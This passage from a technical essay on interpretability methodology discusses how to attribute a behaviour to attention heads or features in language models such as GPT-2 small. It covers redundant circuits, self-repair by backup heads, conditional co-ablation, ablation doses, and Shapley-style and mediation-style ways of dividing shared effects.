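The sign of an interaction term also depends on where one draws the set's boundary. In the same example, the within-set interaction of A and B is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = +0.4, while the set-rest interaction of A alone is −0.4. Likewise, heads 8.6 and 5.5 in the indirect-object circuit have a negative interaction with each other, but each has a positive interaction with the rest of the model.

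### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also makes it harder to say which set a researcher should measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a model that copies a binary input into A and B and outputs A OR B. The test of a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and compare its outputs with the model's. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model perfectly, and {A} and {B} tie for smallest. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no rule that treats these two circuits alike can choose between them.

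The ambiguity disappears if the test also includes interventions on single features. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it wrongly predicts 0. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when she sets B to 1, and only {A, B} predicts every result. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is the restoration run from the first example, so measuring both shares already covers part of this test.

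However, the proof identifies only the circuit. A still has a removal share of 0% and a restoration share of 100%, even though we know everything about how this model works. More interventions can rule out wrong circuits, but the two shares will still differ because they measure different effects. In a large network, it is also hard to know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

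In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the candidate circuits and interpretations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections deleted. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. These 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. A consistent interpretation is a way of assigning logic gates to a circuit's neurons that fits their activations.

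They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be. They found 159 ways to assign steps to places that predicted the results of every intervention they tested, including some for each algorithm.

Each of the 85 circuits can produce 100% of the behaviour by itself, so saying that one of them "accounts for 100%" is true but not very informative. The count of 85 somewhat overstates the variety, because the search did not require circuits to be minimal. A perfect circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as another perfect circuit.

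The ambiguity increased with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they counted only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

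None of these networks was a transformer, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be different in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They first searched for a small set of connections that could perform the task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. Calling the two circuits P and Q, the results were:

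| | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Fraction of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that belong to at least one of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46, so the real overlap is small but about twice the chance level.

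The last row of the table is more surprising. Removing P lowers accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, though Q should still work if P and Q were independent routes to the answer. One possible explanation is that the 96 connections they share are essential, since removing P also removes these from Q. Another is that Q works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Removing P leaves more than 30,000 connections active, and many of them now receive abnormal inputs that could interfere with Q.

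If we treat 50% accuracy as the absence of the behaviour, P and Q each have a restoration share of 100% and a removal share slightly above 100%. Two almost separate sets can therefore each account for the whole behaviour under both interventions, at least when accuracy is the output measure. A single-valued share doesn't show that the set is the only one with that share.

Chen, Jin and colleagues then found 20 such circuits, and the more they found, the fewer connections all of them had in common. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and they could still find other good circuits when they excluded any one of the three.

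They argue that these circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, rather than only serving as backups after damage. I don't think the experiment with P and Q establishes this. A circuit that runs with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero is far from normal operation, and the search explicitly rewarded circuits that performed well alone and whose removal broke the task. The experiment does show that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task when a search isolates them. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for interpretability methods in general. If the search finds perfect circuits there too, their existence in the trained model is weak evidence about what the model learned.

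### Ways to report the result

The easiest solution is to report both shares, for example "feature A accounts for 30% of the effect under removal and 70% under restoration". Testing more prompts makes each share more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together, so the range between them is not a confidence interval, and each share needs its own. The set can also have effects outside this range, as the example with two of three features shows.

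Only one end of the range may be relevant for a specific use. An engineer who plans to delete a feature needs the removal share, while someone who wants to know whether a feature can produce a behaviour by itself needs the restoration share.

Choosing very similar prompts usually narrows the range, but that doesn't necessarily make the result better. The experiment may miss part of the mechanism, as with the swapped names in the indirect-object task.

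Another option is to change which features are in the set. In the example with three features, the set {A, C} has shares of 44% and 76%. Adding B gives a single share of 100%, and dropping A instead gives a single share of 20%. This changes the claim, however, since a share for A and B together doesn't measure how much belongs to A. Adding features until the set is the whole model also closes the gap, but trivially, so a paper should report the size of the set along with its share. The new set, like any other, should be chosen using the selection prompts.

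It can be difficult to find which other components can replace a head. The backup head 10.10 in GPT-2 small has a restoration effect of 0.481 and a removal effect of only 0.113, which suggests that something else can replace it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing head 10.10 has almost the same effect whether or not all three name movers are also removed (the interaction is −0.015), even though the head behaves much like them. Adding heads with a known role to the set doesn't guarantee that the restoration and removal effects will match either. The removal effect is larger than the restoration effect even for the complete indirect-object circuit of 26 heads.

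Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to treat the interaction as a finding in its own right, as epidemiologists sometimes do. They cite a study of gastric patients in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in younger people but prevent it in older ones. A single average effect would have hidden this difference between the age groups.

For a mediation share, this means dividing the total effect into three parts instead of two. If the interaction is negative, the parts are the effect that requires the set, the effect that requires the rest, and the effect that either can supply (about 8%, 28% and 64% for head 9.9). If the interaction is positive, the parts are the effect the set can produce alone, the effect the rest can produce alone, and the effect that requires both (about −1%, 66% and 35% for head 8.6).

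The three parts always sum to 100%, but they are portions of the effect only if none is negative. The −1% for head 8.6 is small enough to treat as zero. With larger negative values, reporting the four outputs themselves is better.

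## Finding backups and telling them from artefacts of the intervention

A feature can have a removal share of 0% because another feature already supplies the same signal in the clean run, or because another feature starts to supply that signal only after the removal. The four runs used to calculate the removal and restoration shares can't distinguish these cases.

In the earlier example, the output is 1 if A or B is 1, and B is a copy that is 1 on the clean prompt whatever happens to A. In a model with a dormant backup, the output is A + B, and B is 1 only if the prompt is clean and A is 0.

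| | Copy | Dormant backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B in the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| B after the removal of A | 1 | 1 |
| Removal share of A | 0% | 0% |
| Restoration share of A | 100% | 100% |
| Removal share of A with B held at its clean value | 0% | 100% |

Removing A while holding B at its clean value distinguishes the two models. In the model with a copy, the output survives because B was already supplying it. In the model with a dormant backup, the output disappears because A produces all of it in the clean run. The ordinary removal share for that model is 0% because B takes over when A is removed.

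### Self-repair before 2025

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues described an early example in 2022, the eight backup name movers of GPT-2 small. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that MLPs late in the model lower the score of the token it currently ranks first.

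Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of the self-repair effect to normalisation and part to a small number of neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls their work the most systematic study of self-repair to date.

Normalisation rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 4 and everything else contributes a vector of length 3 at a right angle to it. The sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1, everything else contributes 0.6. Removing the head raises that contribution to 1.0, an increase of two thirds, although no component has responded to the removal.

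In the intact model, the neurons partly erase what an earlier head has written. Removing that head leaves them less to erase, so the output falls by less than the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda called this anti-erasure.

Normalisation had only a modest role in two experiments from 2026. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small while holding the normalisation scaling factors at their clean values. The backups' effects still grew 81% as much as they did when the factors were free to change. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in larger models.

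### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, which they published in July 2026, looks for the backups of a set of components that the researcher already knows about, called the primary set. In their main test, the primary set is the three name movers of GPT-2 small, and the other 141 heads are the candidates. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
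2. Remove one candidate, measure how much the logits change, and put it back. Repeat this for every candidate.
3. Remove the whole primary set and store the resulting logits as a second baseline.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate in turn and measure the change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract each candidate's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

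A backup ranks high because it matters more when the primary set is missing. A head that matters equally with or without that set scores zero, as does a head that never matters.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the clean run. Adding the same number to every logit therefore counts as no change, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. The method doesn't require labels for the right answer. For GPT-2 small, it takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set, which run in about six seconds on one GPU. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take six minutes.

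With the subtraction, there is also no need to measure interactions one by one. For each logit, the change in a candidate's effect exactly equals the sum of its interactions with the members of the primary set. With three name movers, that sum has seven terms (three pairs, three triples and one group of four).

The earlier example with a backup K and an irrelevant feature N showed why single-feature scores from the intact model can't identify a perfectly dormant backup. On the real circuit, the best of these scores ranked a backup above another head with probability 0.665. Ranking by growth raises this probability to 0.941. Without the subtraction in step 5, it is 0.758, because heads that are important in both conditions also rank high. The top eight heads by growth include four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 include six.

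Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging removal would expose the same heads. They evaluated 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the output change. With these as the primary sets, the score averaged 0.40, worse than a random ranking. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74, while using just one name mover still gave 0.94, so including unrelated heads did more harm than leaving out name movers.

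The proof about intact-model scores covers only scores that treat each head separately. A co-activation score instead correlates the size of each head's output with that of the name movers across prompts, and it reached 0.93 on the intact model.

The benchmark also favours the method somewhat, since Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five likely backups without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it, but contribute little in the clean run. On this list, ranking by growth scored 0.983 and ranking by single removal scored 0.444.

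### Do the recovered heads carry the repair?

A head can gain influence without repairing anything. Gong and colleagues tested for repair by removing the name movers and holding a group of eight other heads at their clean outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. The intact model has a logit difference of 2.57. The other values follow from the losses they report:

| Heads held at their clean outputs | Logit difference without the name movers |
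| --- | --- |
| None | 2.29 |
| Random heads | 2.02 |
| Documented backups | 1.72 |
| Top eight by growth | 1.39 |
| Top eight by co-activation | 0.32 |

The response of the documented backups therefore accounts for 0.57 logits, and the response of the eight heads that grew most accounts for 0.90. The value for random heads is an average that varied widely between prompt samples.

Co-activation has by far the largest loss, although only three of its top eight are documented backups. A gradient-based selection that included no documented backups still had a loss of 1.36. The freezing test shows that the model relies on a group's response, but not that its members are backups.

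Gong and colleagues also tested whether the new heads improve the circuit as an explanation. In a good circuit, removing the name movers should lower the logit difference by as much as it does in the full model. They measured the circuit's drop with every head outside the circuit set to its average. Without backups, the circuit's drop differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented backups and 0.50 for random heads.

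The new heads are still not a close substitute for the documented ones. Removing the name movers and the top eight gave logit differences that were on average 0.99 away from those after removing the name movers and the documented backups, compared with 1.24 for random heads. However, the full output distributions were clearly closer with the top eight than with random heads.

The advantage over simpler methods may also be specific to this circuit. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, along with ten more heads. Choosing those ten by growth damaged copying 6.7 times as much, on average, as choosing them at random. Choosing them by gradients in the intact model damaged it 6.9 times as much.

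### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) disputes the idea that removing a component activates anything. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent backups were already responding to the primary components in the clean run, and that researchers misread this because they compare only two points, with the component and without it.

They put every replacement value on a common scale:

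dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (value on the other prompt − clean value)

The midpoint is halfway between the feature's values on the two prompts of a pair. If a feature is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, the doses for the true statement are:

| New value | Dose |
| --- | --- |
| 6 (clean value) | +1 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 |
| 2 (value on the other prompt) | −1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 |

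Zero ablation overshoots here because it pushes the feature past the value that means "false". On the false statement its dose is +2, so it strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

Replacing a feature with its average can also overshoot. On the indirect-object task, the typical dose under this replacement was about 0 for name-mover heads 9.9 and 9.6, but doses fell outside −1 to +1 in 8% of prompt pairs for 9.9 and 40% for 9.6. On a task with true and false statements, doses reached a magnitude of 5.1.

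A dose can be large even when the replacement activation is normal. If a feature is 5.1 on one prompt and 4.9 on the other, replacing it with an average of 4 is a dose of −10 for the first prompt, even if 4 is a common value elsewhere. The percentages measure how often the replacement is out of proportion to the difference between the two prompts.

The 8% and 40% figures are percentages of prompt pairs, so they don't mean that 8% or 40% of the repair is an artefact. According to Ahmad and colleagues, overshooting makes the measured amount of repair arbitrary, but the compensation comes from a response present at every dose. Patching with matched counterfactual values always has a dose of −1, so it avoids uncontrolled doses, but later components can still respond.

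To measure that response, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly influence the answer. They report that the core accounts for 53–57% of the total effect, but this figure comes from swapping the core's values on both prompts of each pair. It equals the sum of the removal and restoration shares, so their average is only 26–28%.

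They then set the core to several doses and measured the contribution of later neurons and directions at each one. Between −1 and +1, most contributions followed a line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

When a component's slope is negative, its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the combined margin for the right answers by 2.1 logits in the clean run and raised it by 1.1 at a dose of −1. Of 81 later directions, 52 were counterweights, 16 had positive slopes, and 13 had no clear slope. These proportions may not hold generally, because the directions all promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

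Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 also predicted the contributions at −½ and +½ fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance. A quadratic curve predicted them better, so the experiment supports a smooth response but not specifically a linear one.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven had clear slopes, all of them negative. Head 10.7, the negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next steepest.

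### A switch or a gradual response

Any component that compensates for a loss must contribute more after it, so a negative slope doesn't settle the dispute. Even Gong and colleagues' theoretical example of a dormant backup has a linear response. Its output is P + (1 − P)·K, so K contributes 1 − P when K is active. This contribution is zero in the clean run, where P is 1, and rises in proportion to the loss of P. A component can therefore have no effect in the clean run and still respond to the slightest change in the primary set.

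The accounts make different predictions for small changes to the clean run. If a backup is a switch, its contribution should rise only once the name movers have been weakened past some threshold. If the response is already in place, the contribution should start to rise as soon as the name movers are weakened at all. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would fail for a component that has almost no such response in the clean model but becomes active under ablation.

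The available data look gradual. Gong and colleagues weakened the three name movers in four equal steps and measured the average loss from also removing one backup:

| Name movers weakened by | Loss from removing a backup |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The even steps support Ahmad and colleagues' view, but averages can hide abrupt switches. If backups switch on at different thresholds, or if one backup's threshold varies from prompt to prompt, the average can still rise in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues' curves are also averages over prompt pairs. A decisive test would plot each head's response on each prompt pair separately, with several small doses close to the clean value.

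Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope for this head. The two results are compatible, because Ahmad and colleagues changed only two of the three name movers and measured the total effect. They also report a clear slope for all ten heads when they use different reference values.

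This circuit probably compensates in more than one way. Removing the name movers takes away a direct contribution of 2.52 logits. According to Gong and colleagues, the documented backups then rise from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The remaining 133 heads rise from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. About half of the recovery among the heads therefore comes from outside the documented list.

Head 10.7 is a plausible source of much of this, given its steep slope. It has less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Conditional co-ablation is poorly suited to finding this kind of repair because it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If a head's harmful effect shrinks, its growth score is negative, even though the change helps the model.

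### Ablating a community of 30 heads

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the indirect-object study) looks for groups of related heads using only the model's weights. For each pair of heads, it calculates how well the directions the earlier head writes to match those the later head reads from. It then links the pairs with unusually strong matches and divides the resulting network into communities.

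In GPT-2 small, one of the five communities has 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Wang tested it on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the second half only by copying, so the drop in its prediction error from the first half to the second measures its ability to copy. He replaced each head's output by its average over a text corpus:

| Ablated heads | Copying ability lost |
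| --- | --- |
| Whole community (30 heads) | 94.7% |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Random sets with the same number of heads per layer (median) | 1.9% |

Wang reports that the other 25 heads have almost no effect individually, and concludes that they carry redundant machinery. Including them does increase the loss by 33.9 percentage points, but many small effects could add up to that much without any redundancy.

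Ablating the 25 heads as a group would help show whether their effect adds to that of the induction heads. It would if the score dropped by about 34 points, whereas almost no drop would mean that the 34 points come from an interaction between the groups. One would also have to remove the induction heads while holding the others at their clean outputs to find out whether the 25 heads were already copying or started only after the induction heads were removed.

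The ablation gave similar results in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, a community can contain more than half of a layer's heads, which makes it less useful for narrowing down candidates.

### Letting later components respond or holding them fixed

The name movers' share of the logit difference depends on how the rest of the model is allowed to respond to their removal. If all later heads can respond, the loss is 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. Holding the eight documented backups at their clean outputs raises the loss to 0.85, or 33%. Holding the top eight heads by co-activation fixed instead raises it to 88%.

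The share measured with components free to respond is the ordinary removal share. It can be used to predict what will happen if someone removes the set, because the edited model will respond in the same way. It is also the better default, since it doesn't require a list of backups.

The share with fixed components measures how much the set supplied in the clean run, before anything compensated for its loss. It suits a claim about how the model normally produces a behaviour. The difference between the two shares, here 22 percentage points, measures how much the fixed components compensate when they are free to change.

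That difference can also include the effect of later components that counteract the set. Suppose A adds 1 to the output, a later component subtracts 0.8 in response to A, and the rest of the model adds 0.8. The clean output is 1. Removing A lowers it to 0.8 if the later component can respond, and to 0 if that component keeps subtracting 0.8. A's share is 20% if we count its net effect, or 100% if we count what it adds before the later component's subtraction.

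A researcher should hold fixed only the later components that she has reason to regard as compensating, because many later components pass the signal on. For example, if she removes S-inhibition head 8.6 but holds the name movers it steers at their clean outputs, most of the head's measured effect disappears. She should choose which components to fix using the selection prompts, and list them next to the share.

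## Dividing a shared effect among overlapping features

A researcher who reports a joint share of 60% for 20 features may still need a number for each of them, perhaps because she has time to inspect only five. If the features overlap, she can't get these numbers from measurement alone. For example, when either feature A or feature B is enough to produce a behaviour, she also needs a rule for dividing the effect between them.

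### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Applied to features, it starts from the counterfactual run and switches the features to their clean values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output at its turn, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For two features that are each enough alone:

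| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 100% | 0% |
| B, then A | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

For *n* features, let *V*(*S*) be the effect when the features in *S* have their clean values and the others have their counterfactual values. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ *w*(*S*) × [*V*(*S* and *j*) − *V*(*S*)], with *w*(*S*) = |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!

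The sum includes every set *S* that doesn't contain *j*, and the weight *w*(*S*) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to the joint effect.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- **Null feature:** a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
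- **Additivity:** if an output measure is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Efficiency and symmetry are enough to give A and B 50% each. Symmetry is a convention about fairness rather than a fact about the model. If A is in layer 5 and B is in layer 10, a researcher could just as consistently give A all the credit because it comes first.

With more features, the axioms together imply that every interaction is split equally among its members. A feature keeps the whole of its single effect and gets half of each pair interaction it belongs to, a third of each triple interaction, and so on. In the example, restoring A alone has an effect of 100% and A's interaction with B is −100%, so A gets 100 − 50 = 50%. Removing A alone has an effect of 0% and the interaction is +100%, so A again gets 0 + 50 = 50%.

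Removal and restoration give the same Shapley values because removing features in one order passes through the same states as restoring them in the reverse order. This holds only if the features include everything that differs between the two runs. To study a single feature, a researcher can meet this condition by treating the rest of the model as a second player. The feature's Shapley value is then the average of its removal and restoration shares. This average is about 40% for name-mover head 9.9 (8% by removal, 72% by restoration) and about 17% for S-inhibition head 8.6 (34% by removal, −1% by restoration). The averages alone don't show that head 9.9 has substitutes or that head 8.6 depends on other heads.

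If the division covers only the features in the set, the researcher has to choose a state for the rest of the model. Suppose she divides the effect of the set {A, C} in the earlier example, where the output is 0.8·min(1, 0.7A + 0.7B) + 0.2C. A's Shapley value is 24% if B stays at its clean value, 56% if B stays at its counterfactual value, and 40% if B takes part in the division.

### Splitting a feature

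Suppose a finer autoencoder replaces A with two interchangeable copies, A₁ and A₂, and any one of A₁, A₂ and B is enough to produce the behaviour. By symmetry, each of the three gets 33%, so B's share falls from 50% to 33% although the model is unchanged. With nine copies of A, B's share would be 10%.

Joint shares don't have this problem. The set {A₁, A₂} has a removal share of 0% and a restoration share of 100%, as A did before the split.

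Splitting A into A₁ and A₂ lowers B's share from 50% to 33% when both copies are active on the same prompt and each is enough alone to produce the effect. B keeps its 50% if both are active but each supplies only half of what A supplied. B also keeps 50% if A₁ is active on half of the prompts and A₂ on the other half, because only one of them shares the effect with B on any given prompt. A₁ and A₂ then average 25% each. Larger autoencoders often split latents in this last way, dividing a general latent into more specific ones that respond to different texts.

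One remedy is to divide the effect first between groups and then within each group. With the groups {A₁, A₂} and {B}, B gets 50% again and each copy gets 25%. Game theorists call this two-stage rule the Owen value.

The grouping has to come from information other than the patching results, because the output depends on A₁, A₂ and B in the same way. The researcher could group latents whose decoder directions are nearly parallel, or those that correspond to the same latent in a smaller autoencoder. B's value can change with the grouping, so she should choose the groups before calculating the values.

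### Features with a positive value that the model doesn't need

Removing a feature with a Shapley value of 50% does not necessarily reduce the behaviour by 50%. If either of two features, A or B, is enough to produce the whole behaviour, each gets 50%, but removing only one of them leaves the behaviour unchanged.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this objection about collections of models, where an operator may want to know which ones to retire. A model can behave exactly like a weighted mixture of the others and still have a positive Shapley value. The paper concludes that Shapley values are suited to sharing rewards fairly, not to identifying units that can be removed without loss. The same argument applies to features inside one model.

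Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give a statistical example in which a random variable X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with noise added at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ provide no further information about the outcome. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃, so the two redundant variables get 39% of the total.

Their alternative, MinShap, replaces the average over orders with the minimum. X₁ and X₂ then get zero, because each adds nothing in at least one order. The method relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. If this holds, a minimum of zero means that the feature is redundant given all the others.

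The researcher still can't assume it is safe to delete every feature with a minimum of zero. When either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, both have a minimum of zero, but deleting both eliminates the behaviour. She has to test the remaining features again after each deletion.

Null monotonicity is also doubtful for many language-model features. If a behaviour needs both A and B, A adds nothing alone but 100% once B is present. A's minimum contribution is therefore zero, even though removing A eliminates the behaviour. Head 8.6 is close to this case. Zheng and Raskutti consider null monotonicity plausible for sparse-autoencoder latents, whose effects they expect to be roughly additive. They acknowledge that strong redundancy and nonlinear interactions can violate it in circuits.

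In statistics, taking the minimum over many orders also helps stabilise noisy estimates. Zheng and Raskutti repeatedly selected variables from simulated data and measured the overlap between the selections. In a mostly linear example, the average overlap was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for a method that leaves out one variable at a time. This advantage matters less in a language model, where a researcher can directly measure the effect of removing a feature from the intact model. If null monotonicity holds, that one removal shows whether the minimum is zero.

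### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

If the set is small enough, researchers can measure every subset instead of choosing a rule in advance. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) did this for ten heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They kept each subset of the ten intact and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from prompts with unrelated names. Measuring all 1,024 subsets took about 21 minutes on one CPU, with 30 prompts for each of five random seeds.

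For each head, they calculated how much adding it to a subset of the other nine changed the logit difference. Five of the ten heads show how much this depends on the subset:

| Head | Role | Smallest contribution | Contribution without the other nine | Largest contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 |
| 9.9 | name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
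| 10.0 | name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 |
| 9.6 | name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 |

A Shapley value would replace each range with one weighted average. MinShap uses the smallest contribution, which is negative for all three name movers.

Aghilar and colleagues found that head 9.9 contributes almost nothing without the other nine heads, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring it alone recovers about 70% of the total effect. The results probably differ because Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the head's stored clean output, which already carries the right name, while Aghilar and colleagues let the head compute its own output. When head 9.9 computes its output without the S-inhibition heads, it lacks much of the information about which name to attend to.

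For each pair of heads, they also measured synergy and redundancy across all subsets of the other eight heads. Synergy is the largest amount by which the pair's joint contribution exceeds the sum of the two heads' separate contributions, and redundancy is the largest amount by which it falls short of that sum. The net score is synergy minus redundancy.

The most redundant pair is induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0, with a net score of −0.226. Both help detect that a name has occurred twice, so it makes sense that one can partly replace the other. Their synergy is zero, so no subset of the other heads makes them worth more together than separately.

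Aghilar and colleagues report that heads 5.5 and 7.3 are the most synergistic pair, with a net score (synergy minus redundancy) of +0.193. Head 5.5 is an induction head, and head 7.3 is an S-inhibition head, which uses the signal that induction heads provide. But this ranking conflicts with their averages by role. The four pairs of head 5.5 with an S-inhibition head have an average synergy of 0.383 and an average redundancy of 0.003, so at least one pair must have a net score of 0.380 or more. Cooperation between these two kinds of head is plausible, but the ranking of individual pairs needs checking.

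A net score can also hide that two features both cooperate and substitute for each other. Pairs of name movers have an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165, so they cooperate in some contexts and substitute for each other in others. The net score is the difference, about +0.11, which on its own suggests only mild cooperation.

Aghilar and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point for an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three features are 1. If the replacement values are random zeros and ones, knowing one or two of the features doesn't help predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some interaction scores assign zero to every pair and so miss the effect. Others assign +¼ or −¼ to every pair, even though no two features interact without the third. The proof covers only this case, not every model with interactions.

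The results for a pair also depend on which other heads are in the analysis. In the analysis of ten heads, the six pairs of S-inhibition heads have an average synergy of 0.200 and an average redundancy of 0.039. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the average synergy of the same six pairs fell to 0.148 and their average redundancy rose to 0.158. Sampling may explain part of this change, because 26 heads have 67 million subsets, presumably too many to test them all.

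### Reporting the interaction separately

Epidemiologists can report the overlap as a separate term instead of dividing it. VanderWeele's four-way decomposition splits the total effect into a part due to mediation alone, a part due to interaction alone, a part due to both, called the mediated interaction, and a part due to neither. If the mediator is a set of features, the mediated interaction is the set-rest interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) restates and extends VanderWeele's decomposition.

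The reference interaction, which is the part due to interaction alone, depends on the mediator's reference value. It is zero if that value is taken from the counterfactual run, leaving the three parts used earlier for heads 9.9 and 8.6. If the reference value is zero, the reference interaction can be nonzero. Suppose the output is P·F, where the rest of the model changes P from 0 to 1 and feature F changes from 1 to 3. The total effect is 3. With a reference value of zero, this consists of a reference interaction of 1, from the value F already had in the counterfactual run, and a mediated interaction of 2, from F's increase. With F's counterfactual value as the reference, the 1 counts as a direct effect instead.

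With two mediators, Gao and colleagues split the effect into ten terms. Three are reference interactions, which disappear with counterfactual reference values. For features A and B, the other seven are the separate effects of A, B and the rest of the model, the three interactions between pairs of these, and the interaction among all three. If either A or B alone is enough to produce the behaviour, A and B each get 100%, their interaction gets −100%, and the other terms are zero. If both are needed, A and B each get 0% and their interaction gets 100%.

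The percentages in each report sum to 100%, and they distinguish two cases that the Shapley value would show as the same 50/50 split. But the number of terms roughly doubles with each additional feature. Twenty features and the rest of the model would need more than two million terms, so this method suits two or three groups of features.

Even reporting the interaction as a separate term requires choosing a state for the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues measure the interaction between two mediators with the exposure at its reference level, while Taguri and colleagues measure it at the treatment level. In a language model, the reference level corresponds to a counterfactual state for everything else, and the treatment level to a clean state. If a third component is also enough to produce the behaviour, the interaction between A and B is −100% when that component has its counterfactual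 value and 0% when it has its clean value.

### Effects that depend on coordination between features

Two mediators can also affect an outcome through how their values vary together. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) gives this effect a separate term. Its method assigns each person a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution among comparable people, rather than the exact value that person would have had under the other exposure. The method also works when nobody knows how the mediators influence each other.

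They applied the method to 29,580 women with breast cancer in northern England. Women from affluent areas were 2.8 percentage points more likely to survive the first year than women from poorer areas:

| Part of the difference | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Through neither mediator | 1.3 |
| Through age and cancer stage at diagnosis | 0.7 |
| Through treatment | 0.02 |
| Through the dependence of treatment on age and stage | 0.7 |

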